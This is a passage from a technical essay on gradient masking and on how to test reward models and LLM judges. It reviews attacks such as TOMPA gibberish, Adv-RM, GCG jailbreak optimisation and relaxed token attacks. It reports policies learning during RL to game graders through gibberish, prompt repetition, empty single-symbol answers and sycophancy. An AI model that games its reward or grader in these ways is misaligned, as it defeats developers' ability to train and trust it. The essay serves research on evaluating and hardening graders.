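| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 99.38% | 30.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, Euclidean limit | 87.76% | 4.15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter, per-pixel limit | 98.97% | 14.53% |
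| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 97.90% | 33.83% |

None of this makes the classifier more robust. Because the top class never changes, every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and an attack that uses only the predicted class would get the same answers. The researchers didn't test such an attack. A larger query budget might also help, since most steps at 50° still get the right verdict. But the successful per-pixel Square attacks on CIFAR-10 needed only 11 queries on average, which suggests that the rest had stalled early.

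The researchers tested two attacks adapted to defences of this kind, both built on Square Attack and run against the vision transformer. One averaged ten outputs for each query and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, which reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.12%. Neither exceeded the 33.83% in the table. The averaging attack was unlikely to, because the defence is deterministic and all ten outputs are the same. These results are therefore weak evidence of what an attack designed for this particular defence could do.

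Such a defence can completely conceal masked gradients from someone testing a model from outside, because the masking defeats the gradient attack and the altered scores defeat the score-only attack. A developer who tests their own grader can switch the defence off. The defence would also be hard to apply to a reward model, which has no separate top class to preserve, so altering its score would alter the training signal. An LLM judge that returns a probability for each verdict is closer to the image classifiers in these experiments.

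### Masking as a by-product of training

Masking can also come from an ordinary choice of training method. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied digit classifiers trained with a method that protects the privacy of the training data by limiting the size of each example's gradient and then adding noise. On one small network with a high gradient limit and a lot of noise, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar plateau as robustness. A second architecture trained with the same settings showed no plateau, so the training method alone didn't determine the result.

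Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. They trained some image classifiers with ordinary supervised learning, in which the network is given the correct class of every image. They trained others with reinforcement learning, in which the network samples a class and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Half of the time, the network picks the class uniformly at random to encourage exploration.

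On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network reached 90.74% accuracy with supervised training and 88.50% with reinforcement learning. PGD with 250 steps and a Euclidean limit of 7.0 reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 5.00%, but the reinforcement-learning network's only to 55.77%. During the attack, the reinforcement-learning network's gradients were about a sixth as long as the supervised network's. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the supervised network and about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network, so each step of the attack on the latter partly undid the one before.

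These results show one of the five warning signs. When the limit on how much the attacker could change the image rose from 0.5 to 7.0, the supervised network's accuracy under attack fell from 53.86% to 5.00%, but the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 71.17% to 55.77%.

Transferred examples give the best evidence of how much of the gain is real, because they respect the same Euclidean limit. Direct PGD reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 48.84%, while adversarial examples computed on the supervised network reduced it to 8.29%. The supervised network kept 5.81% accuracy under direct attack, so the advantage of reinforcement learning fell from about 43 points to about 2.5 when the attacker stopped using the defended network's gradients.

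Square Attack gives a similar result, but it is harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues report 11.96% accuracy for reinforcement learning and 11.60% for supervised training. These figures come from AutoAttack, and every model's accuracy stays level or falls from each attack to the next. This pattern would be expected if each attack ran only on the images the model still classified correctly after the previous ones. In that case, 11.96% is the accuracy after all four attacks, and Square Attack accounts for less than two points of the drop.

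Zou and colleagues also describe Square Attack as using a per-pixel limit, and reinforcement learning's advantage had nearly disappeared under that kind of limit even with ordinary PGD. With changes of up to 8/255, PGD left accuracy at 15.76% for reinforcement learning and 13.35% for supervised training. They attribute this to per-pixel PGD using only the sign of each gradient component, which makes it less sensitive to the disruption. Whatever the reason, the Square Attack result can't separate the effect of dropping the gradient from the effect of changing the limit.

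Some of the gain remained when reinforcement learning was combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 32.41% accuracy at the end of AutoAttack, against 19.55% for supervised adversarial training. The gap was much smaller on two harder datasets, with 15.14% against 13.95% on CIFAR-100 and 8.94% against 8.08% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Nobody appears to have tested whether reinforcement learning disrupts the gradients of graders in the same way. Developers train some LLM judges by reinforcement learning, but they start from a pretrained language model, and pretraining may matter. With a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD attack was 65.07% after reinforcement learning and 67.61% after supervised training, so reinforcement learning no longer had an advantage. Zou and colleagues also leave open whether the effect occurs in attention-based networks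 such as language models.

### Measuring masking without an attack comparison

If attack comparisons are unreliable, one alternative is to examine the gradients themselves. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, treated masking as a matter of degree and proposed several measures of it for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The two that worked best compare directions:

- The first is the cosine similarity between the change that a one-step gradient attack makes to an image and the change that PGD makes in ten steps. A low value means that the initial gradient was a poor guide to where the loss is high.
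- The second, called PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between PGD's changes to the image at consecutive steps. A low value means that the attack kept having to correct its course.

Both measures need far less computation than a strong score-only attack. On the first measure, with changes of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network scored 0.72. Two published defences that Gomes suspected of masking, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, scored 0.48 and 0.45. A network trained with clipped gradients scored 0.12, and one trained on one-step adversarial examples scored 0.07. The last network is an extreme case of masking against a weak attack, with 77.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.0% under PGD.

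However, an ordinary network with no defence scored 0.06, lower than any of the masked ones. Its gradients changed direction quickly, but PGD still used them to reduce its accuracy to 0%. A low score therefore indicates a strongly curved loss surface, which may or may not stop an attack. Similar measures also disagree across studies. PGD collinearity was only 0.04 for this network, while Zou and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.8 between successive gradients in theirs.

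Gomes acknowledges that the measures rest on intuition and experiments rather than theory, and that their values depend on the architecture. Interpreting them requires a network of the same architecture already known to be robust, but whether a grader is robust is usually what its developer is trying to find out. The measures' validation also depends on attacks, because Gomes judged them partly by how well they tracked the gap between a model's accuracy under a one-step attack and under AutoAttack.

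### Symptoms, not a certificate

Defenders of the comparison can reply to the sceptics that the five signs can be evidence of gradient masking even if their absence doesn't rule it out, and that nobody claimed otherwise when the signs were first published. Athalye and colleagues presented them as a possibly incomplete list of characteristic behaviours. They also pointed out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

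The reply answers the noise-injection case well. That case counts against researchers who treat a clean checklist as proof, and the technique that exposed the problem, averaging over the noise, was one of the remedies Athalye and colleagues recommended alongside the signs. But even they gave some weight to a clean checklist. When they explained why they thought adversarial training didn't obfuscate gradients, they mentioned that its designers had carried out all the relevant tests. They used this to support the results of their own attacks, which succeeded on some images but didn't disprove the designers' claims.

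The reply also leaves a practical problem. Developers eventually have to decide whether to train against a grader, and a test that can only reveal faults can't show that they have looked hard enough. The reply also addresses only missing symptoms. Even if a missing symptom proves nothing, a symptom that does appear is useful only if models without gradient masking rarely show it.

### What a win, a tie and a loss each license

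Gomes ran PGD and the score-only attack SPSA on the same classifiers, and used AutoAttack as the best available estimate of true robustness. Three results show how the comparison can mislead. The figures are accuracies under changes of up to 8/255, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Score-only result | Masked, according to Gomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
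| Adversarially trained with PGD at 16/255 | 38.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% | Narrow win | No |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | Tie | Yes |
| Trained with clipped gradients | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | Loss | Yes |

A developer who diagnosed masking from a score-only win, and its absence from anything else, would have been wrong about all three.

When a score-only attack beats a gradient attack in a like-for-like comparison, the result puts a lower bound on what the gradient attack missed. The gradient attack may have fallen short because it used too few steps or an unsuitable loss, so the result doesn't show that the gradients were useless. A narrow win may not even show that the score-only attack is stronger. Gomes's figures for SPSA are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 images. At that size, the standard error of a 36% result is nearly five points, so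 a two-point lead could easily be chance.

A model can have some real robustness even when the score-only attack beats the gradient attack. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes an intermediate case where a defence has high accuracy under white-box attacks and fair accuracy under black-box ones, and interprets it as a mixture of masking and real improvement. Suppose the gradient attack fools a grader on 2% of items and the score-only attack fools it on 30%, while the same two attacks fool a reference grader without the defence on 90%. The gradient attack was clearly inadequate, but the defence may also have made many of the remaining items harder to attack.

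A tie between the two attacks is almost no evidence about masking. On Adversarial Interpolation, they agreed to within half a point, yet AutoAttack fooled the classifier on about a third more of the images than either did. Agreement is reassuring only if there is some reason to think the two attacks wouldn't both fail on the same model. The tie should also hold item by item, not only on average.

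If a score-only attack does worse than a gradient attack, the gradients were useful on the items where only the gradient attack succeeded. They may not have been useful on the rest, and the score-only attack may have been weak. In Gomes's experiments, SPSA used 256 samples per step for 15 steps. Even on one undefended network, it reduced accuracy only to 12.0%, while PGD reduced it to zero. On the network trained with clipped gradients, SPSA did far worse than PGD, but PGD still missed 11.5% of the images, on which AutoAttack later succeeded.

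## The view that a grader should be tested with the optimiser that will train on it

A third view is that a developer can skip the comparison between attacks, train a language model on the grader and see whether it learns to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the model in training, known as the policy, submits responses to the grader and learns from the scores. It has no access to the grader's weights or gradients, so it is already running a score-only attack, and masked gradients don't protect the grader from it. Tamber and colleagues accordingly describe the policy as an adaptive adversary. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness had been how long reinforcement learning could run before reward hacking began.

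### Why the policy needs no gradient from the grader

Let πθ(y|x) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives response y to prompt x, and let R(x, y) be the grader's score. Training tries to raise the expected score, which is a sum over all possible responses:

E[R(x, y)] = Σ πθ(y|x) R(x, y)

The parameters θ appear only in πθ, so the derivative of the sum is:

∇θ E[R(x, y)] = Σ R(x, y) ∇θ πθ(y|x)

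Nobody can add up a term for every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇θ πθ = πθ ∇θ log πθ, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇θ E[R(x, y)] = E[R(x, y) ∇θ log πθ(y|x)]

The training software can estimate the right-hand side by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging. It differentiates the policy's log probability, which it can always compute, and multiplies the result by R. It never differentiates R with respect to its input, so *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, calls the scored function a black box for this estimator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes out the same formula token by token for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family.

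Suppose a policy responds to a prompt with either an honest attempt that scores 3 or a trick that scores 8. The grader rounds its scores to whole numbers, so its gradient is zero at both. The policy uses the trick 1% of the time, and θ is the log-odds of the trick. Then ∇θ log πθ is 0.99 for the trick and −0.01 for the honest attempt, and the expected gradient is 0.01 × 8 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.0495. This is positive, so training makes the trick more common.

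Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues had already used the same identity to attack image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They made copies of an image with random noise added, queried the classifier on each copy, and used the identity to decide how to change the image. They made an ImageNet classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong class to 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Their attack adjusts the pixels of the image, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a language model.

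The example shows that shattered gradients, one of the three kinds of masking, don't hinder the policy. Randomness in the grader slows the policy's learning, but the errors average out over many samples. Saturated scores can be an obstacle. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that the gradient equals the covariance between the score and ∇θ log πθ, so the gradient is zero if every response the policy writes gets the same score.

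Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also proved that the same reward model can give high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

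The flatness that stops a policy from improving is therefore different from gradient masking. It is a lack of variation in reward between whole responses, whereas masking concerns the gradient around a single input. The saturated grader from the first section has both problems, since it gives nearly zero to a hopeless answer and to a much better one. Some training algorithms partly correct for low reward variance. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing can magnify tiny differences, provided they appear in the grader's scores.

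### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, called TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), uses GRPO to search for fooling inputs far from ordinary language. A language model writes fluent text from the start, so an ordinary training run begins its search among fluent responses. TOMPA moves the starting point:

1. The attacking policy writes a response to a prompt.
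2. A fixed mapping replaces every token of the response with a token from the reward model's vocabulary.
3. The software decodes the new tokens into text, which is now gibberish, and the reward model scores it as a response to the original prompt.
4. GRPO uses the score to adjust the probabilities of the tokens that the policy originally wrote.

The researchers tried two mappings. In the first, identity mapping, the policy and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the reward model's tokenizer reads the policy's token numbers unchanged. In the second, random permutation, both models share a vocabulary, and the mapping shuffles it once before training. The policy trained on 10,000 prompts from real user conversations, with eight responses per prompt, each at most 2,048 tokens long. The researchers switched off the KL penalty, which normally discourages a policy from drifting from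 its starting point.

They then sampled eight responses to each of 100 new prompts. They counted a response as a success if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, and the second was a related model built on Qwen3-8B.

| Responses | Llama reward model: mean score | Llama: success | Qwen reward model: mean score | Qwen: success |
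|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | +43.78 | 100.0% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The low scores for random tokens show that these reward models don't simply give high scores to nonsense. Shuffling the vocabulary alone doesn't produce high scores either. Before training, the permuted responses had a mean score of −18.15 from the Llama model, and 9 of the 800 (1.125%) succeeded. The other 791 successes came from training on the scores.

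The sharp jump in score near 2,048 tokens, described in the first section, occurred with the identity-mapping responses to the Llama model. The shortest pieces of these responses scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive scores until the jump. Shorter gibberish could still be harmful, because the policy had learned to maximise the score of the whole response, and a policy trained under a shorter limit might have found other patterns.

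TOMPA shows that both reward models are vulnerable, but not that their gradients are masked, because it didn't include a gradient attack. A gradient attack on the same 2,048 tokens might have succeeded just as often. Both models have public weights, so anyone could run that attack and compare the results.

TOMPA is also not quite the test that the third view recommends. It uses the same algorithm as ordinary training, but it shuffles the policy's vocabulary and omits the KL penalty that developers usually include. It therefore doesn't show whether a developer's policy would ever reach this kind of gibberish.

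### Searching for disagreement between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues ran both an ordinary training run and a purpose-built attack against the same reward models. Their attack, Adv-RM, also trains a policy by reinforcement learning, but it changes what the policy is trying to maximise. Because a high score alone doesn't expose a flaw, Adv-RM looks for responses that the target reward model R₁ likes and a second reward model R₂ dislikes. The policy's reward is:

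R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's responses to the prompt. The constant C is large enough that falling below the threshold is always worse than staying above it. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the policy gains more by finding text that R₂ scores very low than by raising R₁'s score further. Adv-RM needs only the two models' scores, so it too is a score-only attack.

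In a synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. Under their strict condition, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average while the larger model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, counting the best of four attempts on each. For comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 1.34% after 150 steps, three times as many as gave the best policy.

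They then attacked three leading public reward models. The table gives the share of response pairs that the target and human annotators ranked in opposite orders, from 50 samples per method. TextFooler is an older score-only attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Target | TextFooler | Ordinary training, run too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
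| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. The success rate depends on who decides which responses are bad. For the 70B model, it fell from 83% to 24% when Llama 405B replaced the human annotators. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too.

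These results count against a literal form of the third view. The optimiser that developers would use, run for three times as long as was useful, missed most of the faults found with a different objective. Supporters can reply that it also did less damage. The over-trained policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting, and a developer who plans only that much training may not care about faults that the training never reaches. This reply holds only while the policy, the prompts and the length of training stay the same.

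Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response that both reward models score highly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, argue that reward models often share such biases because they learn from similar data. Their attacking policy needs no second reward model. It tries to score highly while evading a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to detect exploitation.

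Beigi and colleagues retrained reward models on examples from each attack, then used the retrained models to train Llama-3.1-8B. The rate of sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, was 47.6% with Adv-RM's examples and 43.1% with examples from their own attack. The gap is modest but consistent with their argument.

Bukharin and colleagues also used the adversarial responses as training data. They paired each one with a good ordinary response, marked the adversarial response as rejected, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preferences and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. Policies trained on the resulting reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on conventional ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark, barely changed,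 at 83.99% against 83.29%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Either most of the exploits were gone or Adv-RM could no longer find them. A failed gradient attack leaves the same ambiguity. The longer training runs are evidence of a real improvement, because they used a different search and outside judges. But Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested these retrained models against standard attacks.

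### What a clean training run leaves open

A policy can only learn an exploit that it happens to try. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much this limits the search. They trained a small language model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward, and watched for fourteen known kinds of empty answer that some judges accept as correct. For each kind they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect per training step:

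exposure = responses per step × the policy's rate of producing it × the judge's rate of accepting it

They varied the policy's rate by first fine-tuning it on data that contained some of these empty answers. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first exploit was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

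No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. One judge accepted a single symbol as the answer to 63% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the policy would have to write that symbol in about 1.2% of its responses to reach an exposure of 1.92. Without the special fine-tuning, the policy produced any of the fourteen kinds of pattern in 19 of 174,760 responses, or about 0.01%.

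All three policies that had seen the empty answers in fine-tuning learned to exploit one vulnerable judge, but none of the three matching control policies fine-tuned without those answers did. The judge, algorithm, prompts and number of steps were the same. A developer who had tested the judge only with the control policies would have seen no exploitation in three runs, even though other policies could exploit it within 300 steps.

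The choice of prompts also matters. The policy learned every exploit on hard problems and none on easy ones. Most responses to an easy problem are rewarded anyway, so GRPO gives a trick that the grader accepts little advantage over the rest of its group. On hard problems the advantage was about 2.6 times as large.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a similar limit in a puzzle world where small language models had to learn to switch tools after the usual one failed. Switching is the right move there, not an exploit, but the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a reward. They used the starting model to estimate how many groups of attempts in a run would include at least one that switched and won. When they expected about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did when they expected 35, and nine in ten did when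 they expected 80.

The count also shows that a run can come out clean because it had too little training. When the pretraining data showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer still. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when they had four or eight times as much training. Group size mattered too. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256, because the same number of attempts makes fewer groups when each group is larger.

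A developer can use this kind of count to judge how much evidence a clean run provides. A run of 300 steps, with 32 groups of eight responses per step, contains 9,600 groups. The policy must produce an exploit that the grader accepts about once in 2,200 responses for the expected number of successful groups to reach 35. At lower rates, the run would probably be clean even if the exploit worked perfectly. The threshold of 35 doesn't apply directly to other settings, because it changed with the learning rate and model size, and the exploits that Lyu and colleagues observed needed between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before they took hold.

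The KL penalty restricts the search further. If β is the strength of the penalty and π_ref the starting policy, then the best possible policy, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) states it, is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a billion and scores 5 points more than any other response. With β = 0.5, its probability grows by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, and is still only about 1 in 45,000 after training. With β = 0.2, the factor is e²⁵, about 72 billion, and the trained policy produces the exploit almost every time. A real run might still never find it, because the policy has to sample it first. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with β = 0, the objective does not refer to the starting model. TOMPA uses this setting.

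The KL penalty reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6% without a KL penalty, and to 53.8% with one, when Beigi and colleagues trained it on a reward model that favoured agreement.

A clean run is therefore evidence about one combination of grader, starting policy, prompts, penalty and budget. It is the most relevant test available to a developer about to repeat that exact combination, although Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that runs with identical settings could end differently. It is much weaker evidence about the grader itself, which other developers may use with a stronger policy or to pick the best of many samples.

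### Where masked gradients still matter

Even if masked gradients never stopped a policy from exploiting a grader, they would still mislead anyone who uses gradients to examine one. Testing a grader with a training run takes a lot of compute. Adv-RM's attacking policy took about 12 hours to train on 16 GPUs, and the test has to be repeated whenever the grader changes. A gradient attack can start from any response, including kinds of text that the policy would almost never write, so it may find faults that a training run would miss. But if the gradients are masked, the attack can fail to find those faults and make the grader look sound.

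Adversarial training has the same problem. Tamber and colleagues train reward models against two gradient-based perturbations, among others. One moves the token embeddings a single step in the direction that most increases the training loss. The other, based on an attack called HotFlip, uses the gradient to choose token swaps. The training then penalises the model if the altered text scores higher than the original. A model can avoid this penalty either by becoming robust to such swaps or by changing its gradients so that they no longer point to the harmful ones.

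Gomes trained an image classifier on one-step adversarial examples, and it resisted one-step attacks but not PGD, which gives some reason to worry about the second outcome. Tamber and colleagues guard against this by testing their models with several attacks that don't use gradients and with much longer searches than they use in training, up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step. They found that smaller attack budgets could make a model look misleadingly robust.

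## Whether gradient attacks on text are strong enough to compare against

When a score-only attack beats a gradient attack, this suggests masking only if the gradient attack is strong on unmasked models. Gradient attacks usually are strong on images, but they may not be on text, because a language model has gradients for its token embeddings, while an attacker can submit only whole tokens. A gradient attack can therefore do badly on a grader whose gradients are correct, and a score-only attack can beat it even though nothing is masked.

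This is the first point on which the three views differ. Those who trust the comparison say the attacker needs a better gradient attack. Sceptics see text as another source of false alarms. People who test a grader by training a policy on it can ignore the problem, because the policy never uses the grader's gradient.

### Why a correct gradient can pick the wrong token

Let f be a grader's score as a function of the embedding at one position in the text, e_a the embedding of the current token a, and e_b that of a possible replacement b. With the gradient ∇f computed at e_a, the estimated effect of the swap is:

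f(e_b) − f(e_a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇f

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimate for every possible swap at every position. For an answer of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 10 million swaps. An attacker who sees only scores would need a separate query to measure each one.

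Their main target was a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. On this classifier, the gradient attack beat a score-only attack, consistent with the assumption behind the image test. The gradient attack combined several swaps using beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising partial solutions at each step. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong class. The score-only attack, which tried random character changes, did much worse, but it was a weak baseline because it used a simple greedy search.

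The estimate assumes the score keeps the slope it has at the current token. This is accurate near the current token's embedding, e_a, but the nearest useful token may be far away, and the score may curve in between. The resulting error, called discretisation error here, can change which token looks best.

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the score is f(e) = e − e², and the current token is at e = 0. The slope is 1 − 2e, which is 1 at the starting point. The attacker can choose between two replacements:

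| Replacement | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Token at 2 | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Token at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

The gradient is exact, and the function is smooth and has no randomness, but the estimate still ranks the wrong token first. An attack that picked that token would lower the score by 2. A score-only attack would find the better token with two queries.

An image attack would work on the same function because it can take small steps. For a step of 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.01 and the actual gain is 0.0099. The attacker can then recompute the slope and take another small step, repeating this until the attack reaches the peak at 0.5. With text, no step can be shorter than the distance to the nearest token.

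Researchers noticed the problem early. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes an attack that takes the 50 tokens with the best estimates at each position and measures their true effect on the loss. The paper reports that measuring at least 10 was critical to strong results.

*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a language model, examined how well the gradient predicts which token swaps will help. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so a better rank made a swap only slightly more likely to help. A few of the top-ranked swaps were exceptionally good, however. The gradient is therefore useful for choosing which tokens to try, but an attack that always takes the top-ranked token will often pick a swap that doesn't help.

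### GCG chooses its swaps by score

The best-known attack that combines gradients with measured losses is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to find text that makes a chat model begin its reply in a chosen way. To attack a reward model instead, a tester can use the negative of the reward as the loss. With the original settings and 20 tokens that the attack may change, each step works as follows:

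1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions, and from it the estimated effect of every swap. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million swaps.
2. Shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered texts and record the true loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

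The attack repeats this 500 times, so it makes 256,000 queries. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attacks, counts a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass. On that basis, the gradient in each step of GCG takes as much computation as three queries, and the step's 512 queries account for over 99% of the total. GCG is therefore partly a score-based search that uses the gradient to guide the search.

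The way an attack searches can matter as much as the gradient it uses. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the same kind of gradient estimate as GCG but chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou, Wang and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of queries per step and asked them to make a model output exact target strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88% with the chat model Vicuna-7B, and on 3% and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Someone who tested only with AutoPrompt would have greatly underestimated how well an attack using those gradients could work.

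GCG can also work with a rather poor gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the true gradient with a linear prediction from the model's internal activations, fitted in advance. It tested this with GCG and with PGD, which moved the embeddings directly and didn't have to find real tokens. The table gives success rates on harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for such attacks.

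| Model | Attack | True gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PGD on embeddings, ten steps | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GCG | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | PGD on embeddings, ten steps | 49.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 17.2% | 19.4% |

PGD lost most of its strength because it followed the inaccurate gradient for ten steps without checking the result. GCG lost no measurable strength because it still chose each swap by its true loss. The gradient still mattered, since the predictor had learned from real gradients of the same model. Random text in place of the optimised tokens succeeded on only 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B, but that baseline involved no search. Ciosek and colleagues didn't run GCG with a random shortlist, which would have measured the gradient's contribution more directly.

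GCG could fool a grader whose gradients are completely masked. If every derivative were zero, all swaps would tie and the shortlist would be arbitrary, but the attack would still try 512 texts per step and keep the best. A successful GCG attack is therefore weak evidence that a grader's gradients are sound. GCG and score-only attacks both use scores to choose among candidates, so when a score-only attack beats GCG, it may be because it proposed better candidates.

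### Relaxations and the return to real tokens

Gradient attacks on text can also relax the problem by searching a continuous space, where small steps are possible, and then converting the result into tokens.

The simplest relaxation optimises free embedding vectors, which the attacker inserts directly into the model. PGD then works much as it does on images, but most of these vectors correspond to no text. Tiwari and colleagues found that one free vector substantially raised the rewards of flawed solutions on Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, whereas one real token raised the mean only from 0.237 to 0.289. Success with free vectors suggests that the gradients are usable. If an attack on tokens then fails on the same grader, discretisation error or real robustness to text is a more likely explanation than masking.

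Other relaxations stay closer to the vocabulary by giving every token a probability at each position. The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. In the Gumbel-softmax version, the attack computes the probabilities by adding random noise to a set of logits, dividing by a temperature, and applying a softmax. At a low temperature, most of the weight usually falls on one token, but the operation is still differentiable, so the attack can adjust the logits by following the gradient.

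The result may still be a mixture of tokens, which nobody can submit as text. To discourage mixtures, Tiwari and colleagues subtract an entropy penalty from the reward. If p(i, v) is the probability of token v at position i, the attack maximises:

average reward − λΩ, where Ω = −Σ p(i, v) log p(i, v)

The sum runs over all positions and tokens. Ω is zero when each position puts all its probability on a single token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Tiwari and colleagues increased λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, so that the attack could use mixtures of tokens early on and was forced toward single tokens later.

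The function from the earlier example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens at 0 and 2, and the attack gives the token at 2 a probability of p. The mixed embedding is 2p and its score is 2p − 4p², which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.25. The real tokens score 0 and −2, so the attacker loses the entire gain by converting the mixture into its more probable token, the one at 0.

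The penalty helps only if it is large enough. The entropy of this mixture is about 0.56. With λ = 0.1, its penalized value is 0.25 − 0.056, or about 0.19, which is still higher than that of either token. With λ = 1, the value falls to −0.31, and the token at 0 is better. The attack then finds a real token, but not an improvement, because no token in this vocabulary is one.

Relaxed attacks have had mixed results. Zou, Wang and colleagues tested GBDA, which uses Gumbel-softmax, and PEZ, which projects continuous vectors onto real tokens. Neither made Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat produce any target string exactly, even though each attack ran 16 sequences in parallel for every target and kept the best.

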